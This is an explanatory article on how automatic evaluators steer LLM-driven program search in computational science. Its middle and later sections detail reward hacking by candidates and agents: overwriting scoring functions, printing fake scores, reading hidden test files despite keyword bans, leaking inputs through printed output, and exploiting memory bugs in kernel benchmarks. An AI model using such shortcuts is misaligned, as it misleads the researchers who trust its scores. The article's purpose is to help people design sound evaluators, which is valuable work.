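# Evaluator design for AI agents that search in computational science

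## How agents search for scientific programs by score

Evaluator design means writing the automatic tests that determine which programs an AI system keeps as it searches for better ones. Language models now write and revise scientific software in long unattended runs. A model proposes a program, a computer runs it and returns a score, and the model bases its next proposal on the programs with the best scores so far. The programs may solve equations, model a physical process, control a machine or search for mathematical objects, and the score may be an error, a running time or a size. Because the score determines which programs are kept and no one reads most of them, the value of the final program depends on how closely the score matches what the scientists wanted.

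An *agent* here is a language model that uses tools to write, run and revise programs over many steps. A *candidate* is whatever the agent submits for scoring, whether a program, a model or a construction. The *evaluator* is the program that runs a candidate and returns its *score*.

### One turn of the loop

A person starts the loop by supplying an evaluator and a first program, which can be trivial. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives pseudocode for the rest of the loop in the Google DeepMind system of the same name. A controller draws a parent program and a few others as inspiration from an archive of earlier candidates, then puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores. The language model generates an edit, which the controller applies to the parent. The evaluator runs the new program and returns its results. The program and its results are added to the archive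 for the next round to draw on.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, which shows most clearly how the archive selects programs. FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or produces invalid output. It picks two of the remaining programs at a time, favouring high scores and short code, and lists them in the prompt in ascending order of score as version 0 and version 1. The prompt ends with an empty header for version 2, which the model fills in. Low-scoring programs rarely appear in a prompt again, so their ideas drop out of the search. To stop one early success from taking over, FunSearch keeps several separate populations. Every four hours it empties the worse half of them and restarts each from a top program of a surviving population.

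*AgenticEvolve* (2026), a later system, sets up the same arrangement in its system prompt, which names the fitness measure and specifies that higher is better. Only program.py is scored. The agent can use a second file, analysis.py, to test its hypotheses before it commits to a candidate.

### From FunSearch to agents that direct the search

FunSearch evolved a single function of ten to twenty lines to score well on a single metric, usually inside a program skeleton that a person had written. It drew on the order of a million samples from a fast model. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each axis, where no three points lie in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known.

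AlphaEvolve edits whole files, hundreds of lines long, in any programming language. It needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, and one evaluation may take hours on many processors. The evaluator can return several scores at once, and users can arrange the tests in stages, so that only candidates that do well on the quick tests go on to those that take more computing time. Novikov and colleagues applied the system to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best existing construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, has since announced its general release as a commercial product on Google Cloud.

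In both systems, a human-written algorithm chooses which past programs the model sees. In 2026, several groups gave that choice to the model. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, let a coding agent query a database of every past attempt, run its own experiments, and decide which directions to drop and when to submit a candidate. They argue that no single search strategy is best for all problems, and that a better model can improve a search only if it helps direct it. On eleven standard tasks in mathematics and computer systems, with the same language model and at most 100 candidates per run, their agent matched or beat every system they compared it with.

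Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Autonomy Belongs* that this gives the agent too much control. They divide the work into governing the search, proposing candidates and judging them, and would leave only the proposing to the agent. They argue that when agents also govern the search, they write unchecked lessons from single attempts into a memory that other agents read, and the search narrows too early. Their own system, EvoTrias, lets the agent work freely within a task but assigns tasks from outside. It used about 64% fewer tokens, measured by cost, than a four-agent version of CORAL, an earlier system in which agents run the whole search. The dispute remains open because both groups' systems beat CORAL but neither group tested against the other's. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also attribute their lead over CORAL to better handling of the agent's memory, a problem close to the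 one Ai and colleagues describe.

Agents do exploit evaluators, so AgentDiscover and EvoTrias both protect theirs. AgentDiscover scores candidates on a server that the agent cannot tamper with. EvoTrias hides the evaluator's source code and returns only whether a candidate is valid, its fitness and some summary figures. In the particle-physics search in *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), the agent likewise rewrites programs inside its own workspace, and a protected evaluator outside that workspace selects among them.

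### What the agents build

Much of computational science consists of solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat, sound and fluid flow change in space and time. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) divides the use of language models in this field into discovering equations, solving them, and optimising a design or control that depends on their solutions. In discovery, a model may propose the form of an equation while a fitting routine sets the constants, and the quality of the fit guides the next proposal. One optimisation project in the survey evolved the control code of a simulated two-joint swimmer. The swimmer at first reached one of four targets. The evolved code reached all four and, without further changes, eight others that had not been used in the search.

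*CodePDE* (Li, Marwah and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example for the solving stage. It describes an equation to a language model in words and asks for a complete solver in Python. If the program crashes, the framework returns the error message to the model, for up to four rounds. If the program runs, the framework measures its average error on a set of test problems, then gives the model the code and the error and asks for a better version. Li and colleagues tried 16 models on five families of equations, with 100 problems in each. Debugging raised the share of working programs from 41% to 84%. After refinement, the best generated solver had a lower error than a hand-written reference solver on four of the five families. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, its error was less than a third of the reference's. On the fifth family, reaction–diffusion equations, the best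 error was nearly eight times the reference's, because the reference solver used an exact formula for the reaction part, which the generated solvers typically approximated.

Those models and the absolute figures are now well out of date, but a side experiment is still useful. Li and colleagues held one model fixed and ran two other search systems, FunSearch and AIDE, on the same equations, making sure that each could debug, sample repeatedly and refine from feedback. Their overall errors were 0.0047 and 0.0043, respectively, against 0.0044 for CodePDE. Once feedback was in place, the search method made little difference, so the feedback itself deserves close attention.

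According to *AutoPDE* (2026), choosing a numerical strategy that suits the structure of the equation is harder than getting a solver to run. Wan and colleagues conclude from the existing benchmarks that successful execution is only limited evidence of scientific correctness. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) therefore checks first that each generated solver runs, then its accuracy, and then its speed.

### The heat equation on a grid

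The heat equation is about the simplest equation on which to see what a solver does. Take a thin rod that runs from x = 0 to x = 1, with both ends held at temperature zero. In suitable units the temperature u(x, t) obeys

∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x²

so a point warms when its surroundings are on average warmer than it is, and cools when they are colder. If the rod starts with the temperature profile sin(πx), a single hump with height 1 in the middle, the *exact solution* is e^(−π²t) sin(πx). The hump keeps its shape and shrinks. At t = 0.1 its height is 0.3727.

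A computer cannot store the temperature at every point of a continuous rod. *Discretisation* replaces the rod with a row of points a distance h apart, the *grid spacing*, and replaces continuous time with jumps of length Δt, the *time step*. The most direct solver then updates every interior point j by the rule

new u_j = u_j + (Δt/h²) (u_(j+1) − 2u_j + u_(j−1))

With h = 0.1 and Δt = 0.004, the grid has eleven points and the solver reaches t = 0.1 in 25 steps. Its *computed solution* has a height of 0.3684. The *relative error*, here 1.2%, is the size of the difference between the computed and exact solutions divided by the size of the exact solution, where "size" means the square root of the sum of squares over the grid points. A finer grid and shorter steps would reduce the error at a rate that depends on the method's order of accuracy. CodePDE feeds this relative error, averaged over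 the test problems, back to the model.

All of this concerns verification (checking that a program solves its equations correctly), not validation (checking that those equations are the right ones for the physical system).

### Target, score and evaluator

Suppose a physicist asks an agent for a heat-equation solver. The *scientific target* is the property she wants the program to have: accurate temperatures, with a reasonable amount of computation, for any starting profile she is likely to meet. The score is a measurement of that property, such as the relative error at t = 0.1 from the profile sin(πx). The evaluator is the code that computes the score, including its grid, time limit and any bugs. These are easy to confuse, but a score can be badly chosen even when the evaluator computes it correctly, and a bug in the evaluator can produce the wrong value for a well-chosen score.

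In some problems, the score is very nearly the target. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, give the example of finding a network on 50 points with as many links as possible and no closed loops of three or four links. An evaluator can measure everything that matters by checking for the loops and counting the links. Setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve usually took them no more than a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which also concerns mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, reports that some experts spent many months uncovering the hidden constraints that would steer the system towards valid solutions. A solver is a harder case than either because it is meant to work on infinitely many starting profiles, and the evaluator can run only a few.

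### Faithful scoring

A *faithful scoring rule* ranks the candidates a search can reach in the same order as the scientific target does. Write S for the score, with higher values better, Q for the quality the scientist cares about, and R for the set of candidates within reach. The rule is faithful if, for every a and b in R, S(a) > S(b) exactly when Q(a) > Q(b). Only the order matters, because a search keeps and drops candidates by comparing them; a score that doubles every error does no harm. (The "proper scoring rules" of forecasting are something else: they reward a forecaster for stating honest probabilities.)

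The set R makes the definition demanding. If the physicist tried her one-profile test on a dozen textbook solvers, it would probably rank them much as she would, since a method that handles one smooth profile well tends to handle others. But a candidate could have no grid at all and simply multiply any starting profile by e^(−π²t). Its error on the test would be zero, compared with the grid solver's 1.2%, and it would run faster. If the rod started from sin(2πx) instead, whose true solution decays as e^(−4π²t), this candidate's temperatures at t = 0.1 would be 19 times the true values, a relative error of about 1,800%. The grid solver's error on the same profile is 18%. Trials on typical solvers would not expose the fault in the test, because no textbook contains such a program. An agent could write it in a single edit, and the archive would keep it as a possible parent for later candidates.

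These searches are designed to find unusual candidates. Only four of 140 FunSearch runs found the 512-point cap set, which was the goal. Selection strong enough to find such a rare success will also find rare candidates that the score ranks wrongly. An agent that edits a whole repository and runs commands can also produce far more kinds of program than a model that fills in one function inside a fixed skeleton. An evaluator that ranked FunSearch's candidates correctly may therefore fail when the same code is used with a 2026 agent.

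*GAV* (Li and Mou, 2026) presents an environment that gives agents new equation problems, keeps the exact answers private and returns only error and running time. The paper proves a bound on the gap between a program's average loss on a set of test problems and its expected loss on the problems scientists care about. The bound tightens as the number of test problems grows and as their distribution gets closer to the real one, but it covers only a program "chosen without using this test set". Because a search selects a program by its scores, the bound does not apply to that program's loss on the problems used to select it. A sound estimate of the program's quality requires new problems.

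## What a shortcut is, and the forms it takes

A *shortcut* is a change to a candidate that raises its score without a matching gain in the scientific target. Machine-learning researchers usually call this "reward hacking". New test problems would expose some shortcuts, such as multiplying every starting profile by e^(−π²t). Others would score as well on new problems as on old ones, because they exploit the way the evaluator checks an answer or computes its score.

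For a score S and quality Q, a change from candidate a to candidate b is plainly a shortcut if S(b) > S(a) but Q(b) ≤ Q(a). Any such pair breaks the condition for faithful scoring. The word "matching" extends the definition to changes that help a little but score as if they helped a lot. Suppose an evaluator reports that a new version of a solver runs 50 times faster, when it really runs 1.1 times faster. The evaluator correctly ranks the new version above the old one, but wrongly ranks it above a rival that is ten times faster.

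The definition leaves out what the agent intended. An agent may stumble on a shortcut, or follow its instructions exactly and still produce one. NIST, the US government's standards institute, took the same position in a 2025 account of cheating on AI evaluations. It argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the intent of the people who set the test, not on whether the model understood that intent. The drawback is that someone has to say what those people intended.

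### Bugs, overfitting, luck and surprises

A bug in a candidate program is a shortcut only if it raises the candidate's score. Most bugs lower the score, and the search discards them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives a borderline example from KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write fast *kernels*, the small programs that run on graphics processors. KernelBench graded one kernel as correct although its parallel threads shared results without the necessary safeguard. The omission was a bug. Such safeguards take time to run, so the omission was also a shortcut if it made the kernel faster.

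An agent can overfit to a limited set of test problems even when the evaluator has no defect. Suppose it tunes a constant in the heat solver until the error on ten test profiles falls from 1.2% to 0.9%, while the error on new profiles of the same sort falls only to 1.1%. The solver has improved, but by less than the score suggests. Running the same evaluator on new problems would expose this exaggeration, but it would not expose a program that exploits a missing check, because the check would still be missing. A program that simply stores the answers to the ten test profiles is both overfitted and a shortcut, since it does no better on any other profiles.

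A lucky score comes from random variation in the measurement rather than from the program. Running times vary from one run to the next, so among many equally fast programs one will look fastest. Running that program again usually removes its advantage, whereas most shortcuts score just as well every time. However, a program can exploit chance by randomly varying its output. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's commercial users, therefore recommends running each evolved function twice on the same input and checking that the outputs are identical.

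A valid solution can also surprise the people who set the problem. Georgiev and colleagues studied an inequality that relates the zeros of a polynomial to its critical points, where its slope is zero. They believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made the inequality true, and asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs. For a few of those pairs, it found no counterexample. The evaluator was working properly, but the mathematicians had overlooked the condition that the zeros must add up to zero, which excludes some of the polynomials they had been counting on. After noticing this, they conjectured two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

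### Real properties that nobody mentioned

Some candidates exploit a fact about the problem that the task description doesn't mention. *Establishing Best Practices* criticises two KernelBench tasks that allow this, and the shortcut is correct for all inputs in only one of them. In that task, a program must compute the mean of the output of softmax, a function that turns any list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. The mean is therefore always 1/n, so a program that ignores its input and returns 1/n is always right, and faster than any program that does the calculation. In the other task, a program must return x − 2 where that is positive and zero where it is not. If the evaluator draws its random inputs from between 0 and 1, the correct answer is always zero, so a program that returns only zeros passes every test even though it is wrong for every x above 2.

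The 1/n program relies on a property of the function, and the all-zeros program on a property of the test inputs. A program of this kind is a shortcut if the property doesn't hold for every problem on which scientists will use it. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes writing down that range of problems beforehand, in a contract that declares the class of inputs a kernel must handle and requires tests on inputs outside the benchmark. It applies the idea to kernels that skipped operations as redundant or relied on particular weights, and that failed without warning on other inputs of the same declared class. Removing an operation is good engineering if the operation is redundant for the whole class, but a shortcut if it is redundant only for the benchmark's inputs.

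The same question arises for the heat solver. Suppose every test profile happens to be symmetric about the middle of the rod. An agent may use this symmetry to compute only the left half and copy it to the right, which takes about half the work. This gives the physicist a faster solver if she only ever heats the rod at its centre, but if she heats one end, the program will wrongly output the same temperature for both ends.

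Sometimes the range is infinite. In one problem, mathematicians look for sets of N numbers that produce few different values both when pairs are added and when pairs are multiplied, in arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. Known constructions bring the larger of the two counts down to about N^(3/2). On primes of around a billion, AlphaEvolve found valid sets that did slightly better, and their counts were correct. But the problem is about what happens as N grows without limit, and Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage was an artefact of the relatively small N. The improvement is real for someone who needs a good set at that size, but it doesn't help someone studying the exponent.

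So the same candidate, with the same score, can be a solution for one target and a shortcut for another. The 1/n program is ideal for a user who wants the number, but it is useless for a benchmark of kernel-writing skill. When scientists can't say whether a candidate's trick is legitimate, they usually haven't finished defining the target.

### Output that the evaluator does not fully check

The documented cases are easier to compare when sorted by the defect in the evaluator. The simplest defect is a missing check on the output. While adapting benchmark evaluators from earlier work for AgentDiscover, Farahbakhsh and colleagues repeatedly found evaluators that gave high scores to output that was not a solution.

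One task asks for a program that recovers a clean signal from a noisy one. Its evaluator rewards correlation with the clean signal and penalises *slope reversals*, the points where the output switches between rising and falling. It never checked the output's length. A candidate that returned only two samples scored 0.9259, while the exact clean signal scores 0.727. Two samples cannot contain a reversal, which needs at least three points. The correlation between two pairs of differing values is also always +1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points exactly.

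The goal of another task, LLM-SQL, is to reorder the rows of a table before a language model reads them. The model's server can reuse work when a row begins the same way as the one before it, so a good order puts similar rows next to each other. The evaluator measured reuse but never checked that the output contained the original rows. A candidate that discarded the table and returned one long row repeatedly scored 0.994, because every row after the first was an exact repeat. The best legitimate reordering that Farahbakhsh and colleagues found scored 0.737.

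No candidate that does the actual task could match such a program's score. Farahbakhsh and colleagues now compare each output with the task's data before scoring it, checking its shape, contents, completeness and use of resources. Such a check is a *hard gate*, a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet before any score counts. For the table, sorting the rows of the input and the output and checking that the two lists match takes little compute.

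### Conditions tested at a finite number of points

Some conditions are harder to check because they apply at infinitely many points. For example, a mathematician may need a function that is positive everywhere, but a program can test it only at selected points. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was testing conditions such as positivity only on a discrete set of points.

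A small example shows how much room such a test leaves. Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The evaluator computes the average exactly, but tests the sign only at the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Consider the candidates

f(x) = 1 − A(1 − cos 20πx)

for different values of A. At each of the eleven points the cosine equals 1, so f = 1 and the test passes, whatever A is. Halfway between the points the cosine equals −1, so f = 1 − 2A. The average is 1 − A. With A = 3, the function is 1 at every tested point and −5 at every midpoint, and its average is −2. A search could improve its score for ever by raising A, although no function that meets the condition has an average below zero.

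Doubling the number of points would catch this family, but replacing 20π with 40π would get past the new test. Choosing points at random defeats a fixed pattern but can still miss a narrow dip. If f is negative on one thousandth of the interval, 100 random points will miss it about 90% of the time. A sound test needs a limit on how fast the function can change. If the slope of f stays between −10 and 10, f can fall by at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 between a tested point and the nearest midpoint, so a value above 0.5 at all eleven points guarantees that f is positive everywhere. However, this test also rejects valid functions that stay positive but dip below 0.5 at a tested point.

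Georgiev and colleagues ran into this problem in several forms. In their first experiment, they let the system propose any function and estimated the integrals in the score by sampling the function at chosen points. The system always found a highly irregular function for which the estimates were wrong and the score was impossibly high. They write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width. The integral of a step function is a plain sum, so there would be no approximation to exploit.

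Another experiment concerned the smallest share of the possible triangles that a large network must contain, given its share of the possible links. Mathematicians already know the exact curve. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against links. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area scoring better. In places, however, the true curve bulges above the straight line between two of its points. The system placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and reached an area smaller than the area under the true curve. Georgiev and colleagues then replaced the straight lines with limits that hold for every network, similar to the slope limit in the small example: as the share of links rises, the minimum share of triangles cannot fall, and it cannot rise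 more than three times as fast. With this score, the system converged to the correct curve.

They recognised the false result because the right answer was known. On an open problem, the same score could have passed for a discovery.

Exact checks are slow, so the choice of evaluator often depends on how much computing time is available. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast but leaky evaluator that used rounded arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For another, they tested candidates on a coarse set of points during the search and on finer sets afterwards. Sometimes a theorem makes an approximate check sufficient. When the system arranged spheres around a central one, rounding errors made it hard to show that no two overlapped, but once the total overlap was below about 10^(−20), known results could turn the approximate arrangement into an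 exact one.

### Evaluators within the candidate's reach

Even when the agent cannot edit the evaluator, as in AgentDiscover, the program it submits can alter its own score if it runs in the same process as the scoring code. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that, on the signal task, one candidate replaced the correlation function with one that always returned a billion, and received a score of 200 million. Another candidate printed a score of a billion and exited, and the evaluator passed that figure on. The table task had a less obvious vulnerability, because the candidate submitted its table in a file format that can run code when another program loads it. The fix was to run each candidate separately, accept only its proposed solution in a restricted set of data types, and compute the score in a process that the candidate never enters.

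A program can also raise its score by reading data it should not see. In a task called EPLB, candidates must plan how to spread work evenly over processors, and the evaluator scores each plan on the next workload in a recorded series. A candidate that can read the next workload does not have to predict it. AgentDiscover's sandbox hid the recordings from the agent, but the submitted programs could still open the file, and those that did raised their balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. A list of forbidden keywords did not stop them, because a program can assemble a file name from pieces. The agent also found an indirect way to get the workloads, because the evaluator returned whatever a candidate printed and replayed the same workloads in the same order every time. Some candidates printed their inputs, and later ones contained the answers. In the strongest run, this raised the score from 0.153,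 the best legitimate score, to 0.201. Candidates now receive only the public inputs, and the agent no longer sees what they print.

The jump to 200 million would alert anyone who looked at the scores. The rise from 0.153 to 0.201 looks like ordinary progress.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) describes a related case on CloudCast, a task where the goal is an algorithm that sends data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. Some candidates looked for the evaluator's scoring functions in the running program, tried to use them to compare several plans, and kept whichever scored best, instead of working out a plan from the information they received. Such a program has little value as an algorithm because the evaluator isn't available outside the test.

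The researchers found this by reading the programs. The score is 1/(1 + cost in dollars), and genuine solutions levelled off at about 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of about $99. The shortcuts typically scored above 0.015, which corresponds to a cost below about $66. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore discarded every candidate that scored more than 0.015. This was a reasonable way to filter finished experiments, but it is a poor rule for a search because it would discard a genuine algorithm that cut the cost by more than a third and keep any shortcut that scored 0.015 or less.

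In its guide for AlphaEvolve users, Google Cloud recommends several defences, including keeping the scoring code in a file that the model cannot see and rejecting programs that contain certain risky commands. The keyword list failed on EPLB, which suggests that banning commands should not be the only protection. Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, so that every candidate gets the same test and luck does not affect the comparison. But later candidates can memorise a fixed test, as happened on EPLB. The guide also recommends checking the winners on held-out data, which the search has not used. This check would catch memorised answers, but only after the search had used compute on them.

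### Faulty timing and correctness checks

In an early public case, the company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system used language models and evolutionary search to rewrite ordinary machine-learning code as kernels, and the company reported speed gains of 10 to 100 times. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a news report updated on 24 February, outside analysts could not confirm the gains. The company acknowledged that some of its kernels had escaped the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluator.

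*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a memory defect of this sort in KernelBench. The evaluator ran a trusted program to get the right answer, then ran the candidate, which could receive the same memory for its output with the right answer still in it. When that happened, a kernel that computed only part of the result left the right answer in place for the rest, and the evaluator marked the whole output correct. A kernel that did nothing could also pass this way, and would be very fast. Running the candidate first fixes the defect, because the answer is not yet in memory. *Kevin* also reports that many test inputs were so small that the fixed time needed to start a kernel made up much of the measured time. On such inputs, the measured time indicates little about how well the kernel computes.

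Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), re-examined over 200 KernelBench tasks and attributed the reported gains largely to loopholes in the benchmark. Some kernels had shown false gains of 50 to 120 times. The paper introduced a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel from several starting states and on several kinds of input. The old results still need to be filtered before they are used for comparison. To compare its own kernels with Sakana's published archive on 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest kernel listed as correct for each problem, rejected it if a review classified it as gaming the test or merely calling an existing library, and moved down the list until one passed.

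Whether a library call is a shortcut depends on what the task is for. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, lists among the common forms of reward hacking programs that call a ready-made library routine and programs that contain a new kernel but never use it. Both give correct results, but they are shortcuts because the benchmark is meant to test kernel writing. For a physicist who only wants a fast solver, the library call would be a welcome solution.

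### When every check works

Unlike the evaluators described so far, the signal task's evaluator cannot be repaired without changing what it measures. Farahbakhsh and colleagues stopped the two-sample trick by enforcing the correct output length, but the score still rewards smoothness. The clean signal loses points for its own oscillations, so an output that smooths them away can score higher than the clean signal itself.

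A simplified score shows how this happens. Suppose the clean signal is a slow wave with a small fast one on top, sin(2πx) + 0.2 sin(20πx), for x from 0 to 1. Let the score be the correlation with this signal minus 0.01 for each slope reversal. The clean signal has a correlation of 1 and reverses 20 times, so it scores 0.80. The slow wave alone has a correlation of 0.98 and reverses twice, so it scores 0.96. The higher score therefore goes to an output that is missing a real part of the signal, and that output is useless to a scientist who wanted to study the fast wave.

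Farahbakhsh and colleagues left the real metric unchanged to keep their results comparable with earlier work. This is a sensible choice for comparing search systems, but it means that a higher score on this task does not necessarily reflect a better recovered signal. An agent could oversmooth to raise its score, without tampering with the evaluator, reading a hidden file or returning a malformed answer. Better security would not prevent this, because the evaluator correctly computes the score its designers chose.

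## Why searching harder widens the gap between score and quality

An evaluator that ranks a dozen textbook solvers correctly can still give the top score to the wrong program out of ten thousand. The search keeps whichever program scores highest, and a program can score high because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. The search finds more programs of both kinds as it tries more programs.

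### Selection on quality plus error

Write a candidate's score as

S = Q + E

where Q is its quality, in the same units as the score, and E is the evaluator's mistake about it, positive if the evaluator overrates the candidate. (E is separate from a solver's own numerical error.) The equation is true of any score by definition. The argument needs two more premises. E must vary between candidates, since a mistake that is the same for all of them leaves their order unchanged. And E must not fall so steeply as Q rises that the two cancel out.

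Given those premises, a search that keeps the candidate with the highest S favours both high Q and high E, regardless of the agent's intent. The winner's E is therefore higher on average than that of a candidate picked at random. Trying more candidates raises the highest S further, and part of that rise comes from E.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose Q and E are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum, S, is then normal with standard deviation √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal averages 2.51, and the largest of 10,000 averages 3.85. The winner's expected score is √2 times these values, or 3.5 for 100 candidates and 5.4 for 10,000. Because Q and E have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given S. The winner's expected quality is therefore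 1.8 in the smaller search and 2.7 in the larger.

The longer search finds a better program, but the score rises by 1.9 and the quality by only 0.9, and the gap between them grows from 1.8 to 2.7. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased.

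With other spreads, the expected quality of a candidate with score S is

S × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

where σ_Q and σ_E are the standard deviations of quality and error. A more accurate evaluator can therefore be worth more than a longer search. Suppose E is pure timing noise, and there is enough computing time for 10,000 measurements. Measuring 10,000 candidates once each gives a winner with expected quality 2.7. Measuring 2,500 candidates four times each and averaging halves σ_E, and the expected quality rises to 3.1.

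Averaging reduces random errors but can't make up for a missing check. The derivation also treats candidates as independent draws, whereas an agent builds later candidates from earlier winners. If a winner's code causes a systematic error in its score, later candidates inherit the error along with the code, so one overrated candidate can lead to many more.

### When one bug outweighs everything else

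The normal distribution has *light tails*, meaning that large values become rare very quickly. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, they become rare so slowly that one draw can exceed all the others combined. An evaluator's errors can be heavy-tailed when a bug produces enormous scores, as in the signal task where one program received 200 million.

Suppose quality is standard normal, as before, and an evaluator measures it perfectly, except that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds a random amount between 100 and 1,000 to its score. If any candidates trigger the bug, one of them will get the top score, and its expected quality is about zero, the same as a random candidate's. The chance that at least one candidate triggers the bug is about 10% in a search of 100 candidates and nearly 100% in a search of 10,000.

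| Candidates tried | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality, rare bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | about 0 |

The evaluator with the bug is right 99.9% of the time and is the better of the two for a short search, but it is useless for a long one.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a result of this kind for language models trained on a learned reward with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The penalty is meant to stop training from exploiting errors in the reward. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while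 being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they expect that future sources of reward may not be.

Capping the score does not solve the problem for a search. In the table-reordering task, the shortcut beat the best legitimate program by only about a quarter of a point, but an error of that size matters a great deal if no legitimate program can score high enough to make up for it.

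### Goodhart's law and its variants

The general observation is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart noted that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law does not explain why this happens. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of the reasons in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

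*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect derived above, where selecting for the score also selects for the error in it. In *extremal* Goodhart, the score tracks quality over the ordinary range of candidates but not at the extremes that a search reaches. The program that multiplied every starting profile by e^(−π²t) is an example. *Causal* Goodhart arises when the measured feature accompanies quality without producing it. For example, clean signals tend to have few slope reversals, but removing reversals does not make a signal clean. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals, such as an agent that reads the hidden test file to get a high score.

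The four variants also need different remedies. Repeated measurement reduces the regressional effect when the error is random, but it does not stop the agent from opening a file that was meant to be hidden. Only the adversarial variant depends on the agent's intentions.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) asks whether a measure can differ from the true goal and still be safe to optimise. It studies reinforcement learning, in which a policy chooses actions and earns a reward at each step. The paper calls a proxy reward *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. An unhackable proxy may still tie two policies that differ in quality, so being unhackable is a weaker condition than being a faithful scoring rule.

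Their main result is that if the policies include all randomised ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank them exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and a randomised policy can shift those frequencies slightly in many directions. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small shift will raise one and lower the other. For example, if the true goal counts a + b and the proxy counts only a, a shift that adds 1 to a and takes 2 from b raises the proxy and lowers the goal.

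The theorem makes the strong assumptions that rewards add up over steps and that policies vary continuously. It also counts any reversal, even one too small to matter or too obscure for any search to find. Skalse and colleagues show that, for a finite set of policies, there are unhackable proxies that neither copy the true reward nor treat all policies alike.

The theorem doesn't prove that every imperfect evaluator of solvers is exploitable, because an agent that searches for solvers submits a finite number of separate programs, and a relative error is not a sum of rewards over steps. If the physicist cares about a solver's worst error over all her starting profiles, a test that passes exactly the solvers with a worst error below 1% will never rank a worse solver above a better one. But it also won't distinguish a solver with an error of 0.9% from one with an error of 0.001%. To guide a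 search towards the second, she needs a finer score, which creates more ways to get the ranking wrong.

### How search length changes the ranking of methods

Researchers usually compare search systems by running each one once or a few times and ranking them by best score. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested how much these rankings depend on the amount of search. They ran three systems on five tasks, using the same small language model and evaluators. Each system had 40 independent runs, or *seeds*, of 200 iterations per task. From the logs, they calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of seeds and iterations.

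The order of the systems often changed. On CloudCast, the data-transfer task, EvoX came last of the three systems with one seed and first with forty. This can happen without any fault in the evaluator. Suppose one system's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another's have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The second does better in a typical single run. But the best of 40 runs averages 2.2 for the first system and 1.6 for the second, because keeping only the best result favors a wide spread. Oved and colleagues also found that the best way to divide a fixed budget depended on the system. With a tenth of the full budget on one scheduling task, EvoX did best with four long runs, and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of the AlphaEvolve loop, did best with 36 short ones.

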